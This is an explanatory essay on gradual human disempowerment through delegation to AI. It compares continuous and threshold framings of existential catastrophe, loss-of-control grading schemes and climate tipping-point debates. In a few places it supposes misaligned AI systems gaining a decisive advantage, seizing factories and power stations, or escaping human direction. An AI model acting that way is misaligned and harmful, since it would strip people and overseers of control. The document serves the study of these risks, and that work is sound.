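# Does Every Step of Delegation to AI Add Risk, or Is There a Point of No Return?

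## Delegation to AI and the loss of human influence

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people used to make or carry out. For example, a bank may let a model approve loans, and a newspaper may let software choose each reader's front page. People usually delegate because the system is cheaper, faster or better than the staff. The worry is that the combined effect of these steps may be to reduce human influence, which here means the ability of people, alone or together, to change what their economy, state and culture do. Disempowerment is the loss of that influence.

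*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) is the best-known statement of this worry. Most earlier research on AI catastrophe dealt with either deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or building biological weapons, or a misaligned system (one whose goals are not those its developers intended) that acts suddenly to gain a decisive advantage over humans. The paper describes how disaster could happen without either. By October 2026 the idea had reached network news. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

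### From advice to unreviewed decisions

In consumer credit, a loan officer used to read the application, judge the applicant and set the rate. On an AI lending marketplace, a model estimates the risk, and if the lender accepts that estimate, no loan officer judges the applicant. The American company Upstart (2025), which runs such a marketplace, reported that its loan originations in the third quarter of 2025 were 80% higher than a year before. Lenders and borrowers adopted AI lending one loan at a time, without a vote.

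The UK Home Office uses AI to support decisions on asylum claims, but limiting AI to a supporting role may not settle who is in charge. PYMNTS's *UK Home Office Scrutinized For AI Use in Asylum Cases* (2026) reports that the department faces a possible investigation after research by the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, raised questions about the safeguards.

Music is one area of culture where people delegate both creation and selection to AI. A generative model such as Suno composes and performs a track, which musicians used to do. A streaming service's recommendation algorithm picks what a listener hears next, which radio presenters and knowledgeable friends used to do.

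These cases differ in how much the AI system decides by itself. It may give advice to a person who then decides, carry out a task under review so that a person can approve or stop the result, or decide with nobody checking. Engineers have drawn finer scales, such as an older ten-level scale of automation that VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* summarises. At level 3, the computer narrows the options to a few for a person to choose from. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto an action before it goes ahead. At level 9, it informs the person only if it decides to.

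*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a person's possible roles towards an AI agent, a system that pursues a task with some independence, as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper mainly argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. The same model can work under an operator who directs it or an observer who only watches. A society can therefore delegate more without any technical advance, by removing a reviewer. It can also keep a very capable system in an advisory role, if it is willing to pay for the people who take the advice.

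Human reviewers keep control of a decision when they have the time, knowledge and standing to overrule the AI system. If they click through hundreds of outputs a day, they have in practice handed the decision over, even though the organisation chart looks the same. The US Department of Homeland Security has avoided classifying AI tools as high-risk by arguing that a human reviews their output. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion piece by an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls that defence a fallacy. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs offer a related assurance, that AI will not replace the people who process veterans' claims. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports this alongside a complaint from employees, passed on by a member of Congress, that the tools sometimes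 produce incorrect information. Those employees noticed the errors, but a smaller staff might notice fewer, and Democrats in Congress were already worried about staffing.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. The first is explicit control, since people vote and choose what to buy, and governments and firms respond. The second is implicit and easier to overlook. None of these systems could run without human labour and cooperation. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, a firm needs workers, and a culture needs people to make its songs and stories and pass them on. Those in charge therefore had a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content, whether or not they cared about them.

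AI threatens both supports. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems become more competitive than people in almost every social function, including labour, decision-making, art and even companionship.
2. Decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist eventually lose their place to those who do not.
3. As human participation falls, so does the incentive to look after people.
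4. Explicit control weakens as well, because votes and purchases have less effect on systems that no longer depend on the people who cast and make them.
5. Losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, which hampers any attempt at repair.
6. The loss of influence could therefore become effectively irreversible.

Public finance shows how the third and fourth steps connect. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages has to care whether they work and has some reason to give them a say. If its money comes mainly from taxing AI profits, it mostly loses that reason. Elections may continue, but the government could use AI to influence what citizens believe and how they behave, and citizens without wages could apply little economic pressure. They would also have less influence over firms as consumers, because they would have less money to spend.

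Explicit control also depends on people being able to see and contest the reasons for a decision. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes concerns that AI could make US agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Rulemaking is how these agencies write regulations, so the delegation extends to writing the rules as well as applying them to individual cases.

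No AI system has to seize power, or even want it, for humans to lose influence. Each could do exactly what its operator asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is useful but not sufficient. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made the same case in an interview recorded in August 2025. He put the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That figure is one researcher's judgement rather than a model's output, but it gives an idea of how seriously the argument's proponents take it.

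The argument's boldest premise is Kulveit and colleagues' historical claim that social systems have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. Technological change has usually raised human welfare, and they attribute this to workers remaining necessary. It is hard to show that the need for people was the only cause. Pensioners do little paid work and keep considerable political influence, but they live in states that still depend on other people's labour. Political scientists have argued that governments that live on oil revenue answer less to their citizens, but they still dispute how strong the effect is. There has been no society in which hardly anyone was needed, so the premise rests on extrapolation from partial cases like these.

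A second premise is that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share this assumption, and the first step of the argument relies on it. If AI systems stopped short of outcompeting people across most domains, they would still take over many jobs, but the implicit support would remain because states and firms would need people for the rest.

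People may also lose influence before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. Such a team might be more efficient, but its work might express values that differ systematically from those people would express working alone. Economically and culturally important work could then drift away from human values even if a person still held every job. If so, the number of people who remain in a process is a poor measure of their influence over it.

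### When disempowerment is a catastrophe

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less influence over society. In a highly automated economy, for example, a household might live comfortably on a public dividend and have better medicine than anyone has today, but no employer would need its labour, and its members would vote on budgets that AI systems had drafted and no citizen could understand. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or a state that no longer depended on their cooperation might stop tolerating their protests.

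The first condition can lead to the second. People who cannot steer have no reliable way to stop their share of resources from shrinking, even if that share starts out large. Human flourishing requires substantial resources on a global scale, and Kulveit and colleagues infer that permanent disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction or something similar.

In the usage that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord made standard, an existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious example. A permanent loss of influence can also qualify, even if people kept their lives and perhaps their comforts, because they would lose the power to decide what becomes of their civilisation or to fix whatever later went wrong with it. Permanence matters most in this definition, since a terrible century from which people recover leaves their long-term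 potential largely intact.

Not everyone will accept that losing control is a catastrophe in itself. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commentary broadly sympathetic to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people could plan for a future they do not control and try to make it good, but considers success unlikely, especially if the loss of control is unintentional. The disagreement is partly about values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that any assessment of disempowerment involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

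That paper also gives the most careful statement of the permanence condition. It uses a hypothetical score for effective human agency, from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective influence). A low score describes a society at one moment, but disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation, and temporary interruptions of control do not meet this condition.

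### Delegation in late 2026

By these standards the delegation of late 2026 is modest, though in places it has gone further than many people realise. The figures for music are unusually good because the streaming service Deezer runs a detector for AI-generated tracks. In October the company reported that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). However, these tracks draw only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

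Listeners are less informed about the AI-generated music that does reach them. In November, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that 74% of streaming users believed their playlists held no fully AI-generated music. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October, nearly 57% had at least one such track in their playlists. The comparison is rough because the figures describe different groups, a single track was enough to count, and Deezer sells its detection technology. Still, many people seem to have let AI-generated music into their playlists without deciding to.

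An anecdote from government is more worrying. K. Sophie Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, who told a conference in October that his agency no longer had the resources to keep a person checking the work of AI systems. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop. One official's remarks about IT are not government policy, but Rojas's reason for dropping human review was a lack of resources, not that the systems had earned enough trust to work unreviewed. This is the pressure described in the argument's second step, except that it comes from budget cuts instead of competitors.

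These steps all look reversible. Deezer plans to let its users remove AI-generated music from their searches, and a department with the money can hire reviewers again. None of these steps comes close to permanent disempowerment, and another of similar size presumably would not either. Yet Kulveit and colleagues argue that a long run of such steps could lead to it. If people lose influence in small steps, where in that process does the catastrophe lie?

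## What each framing claims

In the continuous framing, each step of delegation adds harm or risk, and no single point is especially important. In the threshold framing, the catastrophe is crossing a particular point, and earlier steps matter mainly because they bring that point closer.

People who argue about these framings are often discussing different questions: whether the process is slow or fast, whether harm rises smoothly or jumps, whether people can undo the loss, and whether anyone knows where the threshold lies, if there is one. Answering one settles very little about the others.

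### Four separate questions

Most discussions start with the pace at which control is lost. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks. It also describes risks along seven dimensions, including linearity. A linear path runs directly from cause to harm, while a non-linear one involves feedback loops, or small failures that combine into a large one. Linearity is worth separating from pace because a slow process can have a sharp threshold.

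A hypothetical national tax office has 40 auditors who can check a company's accounts without AI. The office hands the work to an AI system and stops hiring, and two auditors retire each year. As long as one auditor is left, the office can train a new generation. Twenty years later, when the last one retires, it can no longer do so from its own staff. The office crosses that threshold on a single day, and companies notice no difference then or earlier, because the AI system does the audits.

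In simulations, a gradual cause can also have an abrupt effect. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) raised AI capability in a simulation in small, even steps from 0.50 to 0.99, and human capability fell sharply at about 0.85. Conversely, a fast process may have no threshold. A ministry could hand all its translation to AI over a weekend and still rehire its translators a month later.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes a way to test whether people's real skills decline smoothly or suddenly as they delegate more to AI. If skills decay with disuse, unaided performance should decline roughly in proportion to how much people have delegated. The paper predicts instead that performance holds up until some critical amount of delegation and then drops steeply, and that people past that point become reluctant to give up the help. Researchers could follow matched groups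 with and without AI assistance and periodically have everyone work unaided. A straight-line decline across the whole range of delegation would refute the prediction.

The test has to measure individuals separately. If one person's skills collapse suddenly after 100 delegated tasks and another's after 1,000, the average for a large group can still decline gradually. Similarly, a smooth national trend might conceal abrupt losses in one ministry or industry after another.

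Reversibility is hard to define because very little is strictly impossible. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a totalitarian world government that people have about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. Greaves thinks the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe, even though a good future remains possible. On this approach, irreversibility depends on how likely recovery is.

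*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which normal institutional processes cannot restore lost human capacity. Rebuilding that capacity would still be physically possible, but it would take so much money for so long, in competition with highly capable AI systems, that no institution would rationally choose it. This is a weaker condition than a point of no return, since an emergency effort might succeed where ordinary budgeting fails. The threshold depends on both how fast AI improves and how deeply institutions have delegated, so a society could cross it without delegating anything more.

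People might cross such a line without knowing it. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and uses AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows that the rule is permanent. Everyone else hopes for a successful revolt, which is reasonable given their evidence. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and that people who later discovered the truth would only be learning that it had already happened. If that is right, not seeing a threshold is poor evidence that none exists. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) list the location of the key tipping points as an open research question in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of their position paper.

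### The continuous framing, premise by premise

The continuous framing rests on three premises:

- Human influence comes in degrees.
- Each act of delegation lowers it.
- Each loss of influence matters.

Influence comes in degrees. A citizen who can vote, strike and start a business has more of it than one who can only vote. But there are many kinds of influence and no agreed way to add them up. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of widely consumed culture that people make, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can understand it. If people regained control of their newspapers but lost control of their courts, these measures would not show whether their influence had risen or fallen overall. Comparisons are still possible in clear cases, but "total human influence"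 may not be a single quantity that each step of delegation reduces.

The claim that each act of delegation lowers influence is the weakest of the three, and it is false if taken literally. A tenant who asks an AI system to explain a lease and draft a complaint has delegated two tasks and is better able to deal with the landlord. A small town that could never afford to check a developer's traffic forecasts could use AI to do so. People have long gained influence by delegating to lawyers, accountants and civil servants whom they could instruct and dismiss.

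Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They propose, for example, developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with competitors too fast for humans. They also list as an open problem how to distinguish AI that adds to human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

The premise is more defensible when applied to the whole run of steps. The tenant gains from an AI adviser partly because the landlord does not have one. If everybody has one, leases may grow longer and stranger until nobody can manage without the adviser. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this in culture, parts of which people might be able to reach only through AI, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Individuals could then gain from every step while people collectively lost influence. But this is a prediction about how competition will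 work out, and it needs separate evidence because it does not follow from delegation alone.

The third premise, that each loss matters, is partly a question of values. Kulveit and colleagues grant that a state run largely by AI could bring large benefits, such as less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. They say such an outcome is not obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be less able to correct whatever went wrong later.

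Some people go further and argue that peaceful relative disempowerment could be good. The landed aristocracy lost much of its relative power during the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. Most of the population eventually gained, and aristocrats did not have to become poorer in absolute terms. Humans might similarly live well on property and legal rights in an economy that AI systems dominate. If those systems were conscious, their interests would count too. Greaves notes that the replacement of humans as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors were intelligent and sentient. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Toby Ord as saying that his definition of existential catastrophe does not exclude the value of "successors to Homo sapiens".

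However, Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge that uses the optimists' example of the aristocracy as a warning. English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost their power to entrepreneurs, because owning capital was not enough to keep power in a fast-growing economy. Their descendants could still take jobs, because society needed human labour. It is far from clear who would enforce people's property rights if the courts and the police no longer depended on people.

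The premise is also ambiguous. A loss may matter because it is harmful in itself, as when a town loses its say over a road, or because it makes a later catastrophe more likely. Someone who holds only the second view can accept that there is a threshold, since each step taken without knowing where it lies may add to the chance of crossing it.

### The threshold framing, premise by premise

The threshold framing also has three premises:

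- There is a state from which people cannot restore their influence.
- Reaching it is far worse than all the losses that came before.
- A single line separates it from the states that people can still leave.

No society has permanently lost its influence to AI, so the case for the first premise is theoretical. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even past totalitarian governments needed people to staff the police and the army, and those people could refuse orders or join a coup. An AI-run security apparatus would not refuse orders, and it might predict unrest well enough to stop it before it began. If so, people could no longer turn to revolution as a last resort.

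The usual objection is that people would resist long before that point, as *Why do we need social singularity?* argues. The reasoning also has a gap, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes easier to see by dividing the path into stages: people transfer authority to AI, their agency erodes, they lose realistic means of restoring it, and the loss becomes permanent. Each transition needs its own argument. There is now plenty of evidence that people are transferring authority, but it does little to show that they are losing the means of taking it back, since they may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

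The second premise, that the endpoint is far worse than what precedes it, depends on how long the loss of influence lasts. If that loss lowers society's welfare by one unit a year, the total loss is 30 units over 30 years and 10,000 units over 10,000 years. A permanent loss can therefore outweigh much more severe temporary ones. People who give the distant future great weight find this reasoning persuasive. Someone who cares mainly about those alive today has less reason to distinguish a loss that lasts 80 years from one that lasts forever.

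An outcome can also be terrible without being permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who, in one century, creates an astronomical number of people who suffer constantly, after which the world returns to normal. If the number is large enough, the harm is as great as that of extinction, even though it ends. Greaves calls the case unrealistic, and it does not show that temporary losses of influence are likely to be that bad. But it does show that the premise depends on how bad the earlier losses are, so defenders of the threshold framing cannot assume that they are minor.

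The third premise is that there is a single point of no return. The economy, the state and culture could each have their own. A country might lose the ability to rebuild its human civil service long before it lost the ability to change its government. The chance of recovery might also decline over decades, say from 90% to 10%, without a sudden drop. The point of no return would then be a policy benchmark, set by choosing a probability. The threshold framing can meet this objection by replacing the line with a dangerous zone, but it then can't support the claim that steps outside the zone are safe, at least until somebody can say where the zone begins.

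### Where the main authors stand

Hardly anyone defends either framing in its pure form. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses, both involving thresholds. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades outcomes by degree. The table compares these positions with Ord's and with the gradual disempowerment argument.

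| Position | Pace | Shape of the harm | Can people undo it? | Where is the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's existential catastrophe | Slow or fast | A decisive moment | No | Depends on the catastrophe |
| Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis | Fast | One abrupt event | No | At the event |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis | Slow | Smaller harms, then collapse | Not after the collapse | Unknown |
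| Kulveit and colleagues | Slow | Erosion, with no trigger needed | In the end, effectively not | Unknown |
| Stix and colleagues | Not part of the scheme | Three degrees | Yes, except in the highest degree | Approximate boundaries |

In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord says he uses "catastrophe" for a "single decisive event", not for a set of events that are bad only when added together. In his view, an existential catastrophe has to be the decisive moment of human history, the point at which humanity failed. This rules out a catastrophe that consists only of many small losses, but not one that approaches slowly. Ord contrasts nuclear war, which could come suddenly, with climate change, which he describes as gradual and continuous.

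Kasirzadeh cites Ord's statement as an example of what she calls the decisive hypothesis, that existential risk from AI concerns abrupt, large-scale events. For instance, a superintelligent system with the wrong goal might seize the world's factories and power stations to pursue it. But a decisive event need not be abrupt. The retirement of the last tax auditor was decisive for the office, though it followed twenty years of slow decline. Ord's definition commits him only to a decisive moment, and the hypothesis Kasirzadeh describes adds that the event is abrupt.

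Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that interact and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She allows for partial recoveries along the way. The hypothesis belongs to the threshold framing because the existential catastrophe is the collapse. People sometimes cite it as the gradual alternative to threshold thinking, but only the build-up is gradual. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly describes accumulative loss of control as threats that build up until they reach a trigger point.

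Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has worn away trust. Cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents, markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into wars. According to the hypothesis, a weakened society could collapse after a modest shock. But a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario does not show how much of the damage comes from the earlier weakening.

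Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread, but societies recovered from it, and the hypothesis requires an irreversible collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues combine elements of both framings. They treat the erosion of influence as a harm that grows over time, as the continuous framing does, but they agree with the threshold framing that the existential catastrophe is a loss people can no longer reverse. Unlike Kasirzadeh's account, theirs requires neither a trigger nor a collapse. The loss could become irreversible while the economy was growing and public services were running normally.

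#### Degrees of loss of control

Researchers on loss of control have mostly studied AI systems that escape human direction, but their categories increasingly include delegation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes passive scenarios, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or strong trust in AI systems. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies gradual disempowerment as an accidental loss of control, with examples such as people losing survival skills or being unable to agree to shut AI systems off. For accidental cases, it recommends responses that work like circuit breakers. Such responses need a sudden change to trigger them, however, and gradual disempowerment may never produce one.

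Stix and colleagues offer the most developed grading. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic cost. They placed these 12 on a graph of severity against persistence. They do not intend any of the boundaries to be exact.

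The scheme is more useful as a vocabulary than as evidence about thresholds. The authors used a single estimate of economic impact for both severity and persistence, so the graph cannot show a mild loss that lasts forever or a severe one that ends quickly. "Persistence" means how hard it is to interrupt a harm, which the authors compare to stopping a row of dominoes partway. It does not measure whether people can restore what they have lost. The line between a deviation and something worse is about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted figure that the US government used to identify national-level events. This policy benchmark does not mark a change in how AI systems or societies behave.

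The authors also leave human disempowerment out of their scope because it is so uncertain. Their method would have been poorly suited to measuring it anyway. In relative disempowerment, people can lose influence while the economy booms, so an estimate of economic damage might be close to zero.

Stix and colleagues' idea of a "state of vulnerability" is more useful here. Society is in this state when AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities that a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction could lead to a loss of control. Economic and strategic pressures push society towards this state as organisations give AI systems more access in more important settings. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach it unless people manage these pressures carefully, and that preparedness would then mean preventing a loss of control indefinitely.

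In this picture, delegation exposes a society to a catastrophe that a separate event would cause. The society can therefore cross an important line before any catastrophe happens, and may still avoid one. Many statements of the threshold framing don't distinguish entering a dangerous state from the catastrophe itself.

### A country that keeps its elections

Suppose a country holds free elections, but AI systems draft nearly all its laws and decide nearly all the cases that arise under them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them, and what the existing law is. Oversight boards still exist, but they struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy and may need other AI systems to review those systems.

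On the continuous framing, the main question is how much influence citizens have lost. A good test is whether outcomes would change if voters wanted something else, since counting the tasks AI performs will not answer the question. Suppose a majority elects a party that promises to halve prison sentences. If an AI system drafts a faithful bill within a day and AI judges apply it consistently, voters may have more influence than voters in countries where such bills stall for years. With AI doing the same share of the legal work, they have less influence if sentences barely change, or if the AI systems that advise the government also shaped what voters asked for.

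Under the threshold framing, the risk depends on whether the country could take the work back from AI. One version of the country could keep several hundred lawyers who regularly draft bills and decide sample cases without AI, and its parliament could suspend the AI systems by a simple vote. Another could have closed its law schools and have statutes that have become so intricate that only AI systems can apply them. Citizens might notice no difference between the two in an ordinary year. But if both countries voted to restore human courts, the first could begin the next morning, while the second might need a generation.

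Even the second country may not have passed a point of no return. The effort would take a generation, but it is realistic if voters remain committed and the government obeys them. The country could also hire lawyers from abroad or copy a simpler legal code from a neighbour. These options would disappear if every country were in the same position, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues describe the catastrophe as global.

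This case supports combining the two framings. Defenders of the continuous framing can explain why the citizens might have a complaint now, even if they could reverse the arrangement. Defenders of the threshold framing can explain why the country with working lawyers is much safer. The fact that elections survive is not enough to settle whether the citizens have a complaint or how safe their country is.

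### Which step ended self-government?

In the sorites paradox, removing one grain of sand from a heap does not stop it being a heap, so it seems that no number of removals could, which is absurd. Delegation raises the same puzzle. Suppose a government makes 10,000 kinds of decision, and whenever people hand one to AI, they also give up the power to overrule it.

1. A country whose people make all 10,000 kinds of decision governs itself.
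2. If a country governs itself, it still does so after handing over one more kind of decision.
3. Therefore a country that has handed over all 10,000 governs itself.

The conclusion is false, but nobody can name the step at which the second premise fails. This seems to be a problem for the threshold framing, which places the catastrophe at a particular point. Two of the solutions philosophers have proposed to the general paradox resemble the framings. Timothy Williamson and other epistemicists hold that the heap stops being a heap at an exact step, although we cannot know which. Degree theorists hold that "this is a heap" gradually becomes less true. An epistemicist about self-government would accept a sharp but hidden threshold, and a degree theorist would accept a gradual decline.

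However, neither solution shows how societies behave, because the paradox is about applying a vague word. The tax office's last auditor left on an exact day, even though there was no exact day when the office stopped being "well staffed". Likewise, a society could have a sharp limit on its capacity to recover even though "self-government" is a vague term. Conversely, a legislature could define self-government precisely, as human control of at least half of all public decisions, and nothing in particular might happen when the share fell to 49%.

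The continuous framing doesn't require anyone to identify a point of no return, but it has its own practical problem. If 10,000 steps do equal damage, each does one ten-thousandth of the total, and almost any convenience will seem enough to justify it. Each official who approves a step can truthfully say that it did not end self-government. Some steps may also do more damage than others. Handing over the power to appoint judges probably matters more than handing over the choice of paint for post boxes.

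Greaves discusses a definition that allows for a catastrophe without a decisive step. It compares the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities, at two dates. An existential catastrophe occurs between them if

E₁ − E₂ > α(E₁ − Eₓ)

where E₁ and E₂ are the expected values at the earlier and later dates, Eₓ is the expected value if humanity were to go extinct immediately but painlessly, and α is a large fraction. Greaves says that α could reasonably be 90% or 50%, and welcomes this looseness because the concept itself is vague. She slightly prefers a different definition, based on the evidence available to whoever is judging, but regards this one, based on objective chances, as a reasonable choice.

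If Eₓ is 0, E₁ is 100 and α is 50%, and expected value falls by 3.5 points a year for twenty years, it ends at 30. Humanity has then lost 70% of the value, which is enough for an existential catastrophe. No single year comes close, because even in the last one the loss is only about a tenth of what remained. Ord's requirement of a decisive event excludes this kind of catastrophe. If the definition used in this example is acceptable, people can identify a period in which self-government ended without naming the step that ended it.

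The definition also has a consequence that favours the threshold framing. Expected value already accounts for what is likely to happen later, so it can fall steadily for twenty years only if people still have a real chance of recovery each year and keep losing some of it. If the slide became unstoppable in year three, most of the fall in expected value would come by then, even if daily life stayed comfortable until year twenty.

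## The climate debate over thresholds and increments

Climate policy already combines the two framings. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to keep it to 1.5 °C. Both numbers look like thresholds, but many scientists who defend these limits also insist that every fraction of a degree matters, which is the continuous framing. Climate researchers have argued for some twenty years about how these ideas fit together. They can draw on temperature records, evidence of past climates and detailed computer models, while people who study delegation to AI have nothing comparable.

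### How climate policy came to hold both ideas

The term "tipping point" comes from research on American cities. In the 1950s the political scientist Morton Grodzins described how white residents left a neighbourhood once the share of Black residents passed a certain level, and the economist Thomas Schelling later modelled the process. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* spread the term in 2000, and climate scientists soon adopted it.

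Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) recount in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that some climate scientists deliberately chose the term "tipping point" to make climate policy more urgent. The climatologist James Hansen used it in a 2005 lecture, and later told a state utilities regulator that the emissions of even one coal plant in Iowa could push ice sheets past a tipping point. One plant adds almost nothing to global warming, so Hansen's claim makes sense only if there is a threshold that a tiny addition could cross. In 2008 Tim Lenton and co-authors reviewed the parts of the climate that might tip. They admitted that few tipping points had been convincingly established, but justified the review by the growing political demand for binding temperature targets.

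Kopp and colleagues say that governments set the Paris limits largely because of evidence of economic harm and concern for vulnerable people, although worries about tipping points arguably played some part. Nobody had measured a boundary in the climate at 1.5 °C or 2 °C.

The rule that every fraction of a degree matters relies on less theory. Heatwaves, floods and droughts already do damage, and further warming makes them worse. Elisabeth Gilmore, who co-wrote the critique, said in a Rutgers University press release that "1.45°C is bad, and 1.55°C is worse." The rule would hold whether or not the climate has thresholds.

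### Three traits under one name

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, defines a tipping point as a "critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". Under this definition, the change can be abrupt, irreversible, both or neither.

Kopp and colleagues object that the popular idea of a tipping point combines three traits that don't always occur together: abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplification, in which a change causes more of the same change. Ice sheet loss amplifies itself, because the surface sinks into warmer air as it melts, and people could not reverse it. But it takes many centuries, so it is not abrupt on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point that scientists proposed, but it now seems to shrink roughly in proportion to warming, and it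 could grow back if the planet cooled.

Other systems can change abruptly but reversibly. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) give the example of water, whose abrupt change when it freezes or boils can be fully reversed. They reviewed eleven cases, including magnets, epidemics, lakes and segregated neighbourhoods, and concluded that abruptness, irreversibility and predictability do not typically occur together.

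Several metres of sea-level rise over many centuries would give coastal cities time to adapt or move. The same rise within a century or two would be far more disruptive, though both might be equally irreversible. Someone who hears only that an ice sheet has "tipped" can't tell how fast a rise to prepare for.

### An unknown threshold or a matter of chance

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation is a system of ocean currents that carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. It keeps north-western Europe mild. Meltwater from Greenland dilutes the salty water and makes it less likely to sink. This weakens the circulation, which then carries less salt north, making the water even less likely to sink. Past some point, this feedback could shut the circulation down.

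A 2022 review put that point somewhere between 1.4 °C and 8 °C of warming, with low confidence. The low end is about the present level of warming, and the high end is roughly three times what current policies would bring.

The wide range may reflect chance as well as ignorance. Kopp and colleagues cite simulations showing that, in at least some global climate models, the circulation collapses in some runs and survives in others, even though greenhouse gas concentrations follow an identical path. If there were a fixed threshold at, say, 3.1 °C, every rerun of history with the same emissions would have the same result, and scientists could in principle find the threshold. For these models, no amount of research would identify a single temperature at which the circulation collapses, because the outcome depends partly on chance.

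The difference affects what people can learn from experience. Suppose the threshold is fixed but unknown, and the ocean responds at once. If the world spends ten years at 2 °C without a collapse, people learn that the threshold is higher than 2 °C and that the world can safely stay there. Suppose instead that the circulation has a 1% chance of collapsing in each year spent at 2 °C. Ten years without a collapse don't guarantee another ten, and the chance of a collapse within fifty years is about 40%.

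The simulations can still be consistent with a threshold. Börner and Dijkstra's *To tip or not to tip* (2026) explains that the threshold can lie in the state of the system, such as the ocean's currents and salinity, rather than in the level of warming. Random variation might then push one simulated ocean across the threshold and leave another just short of it, so the threshold wouldn't correspond to any particular temperature. In Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points*, a climate researcher says that he and many colleagues prefer the term "critical ranges" for this reason.

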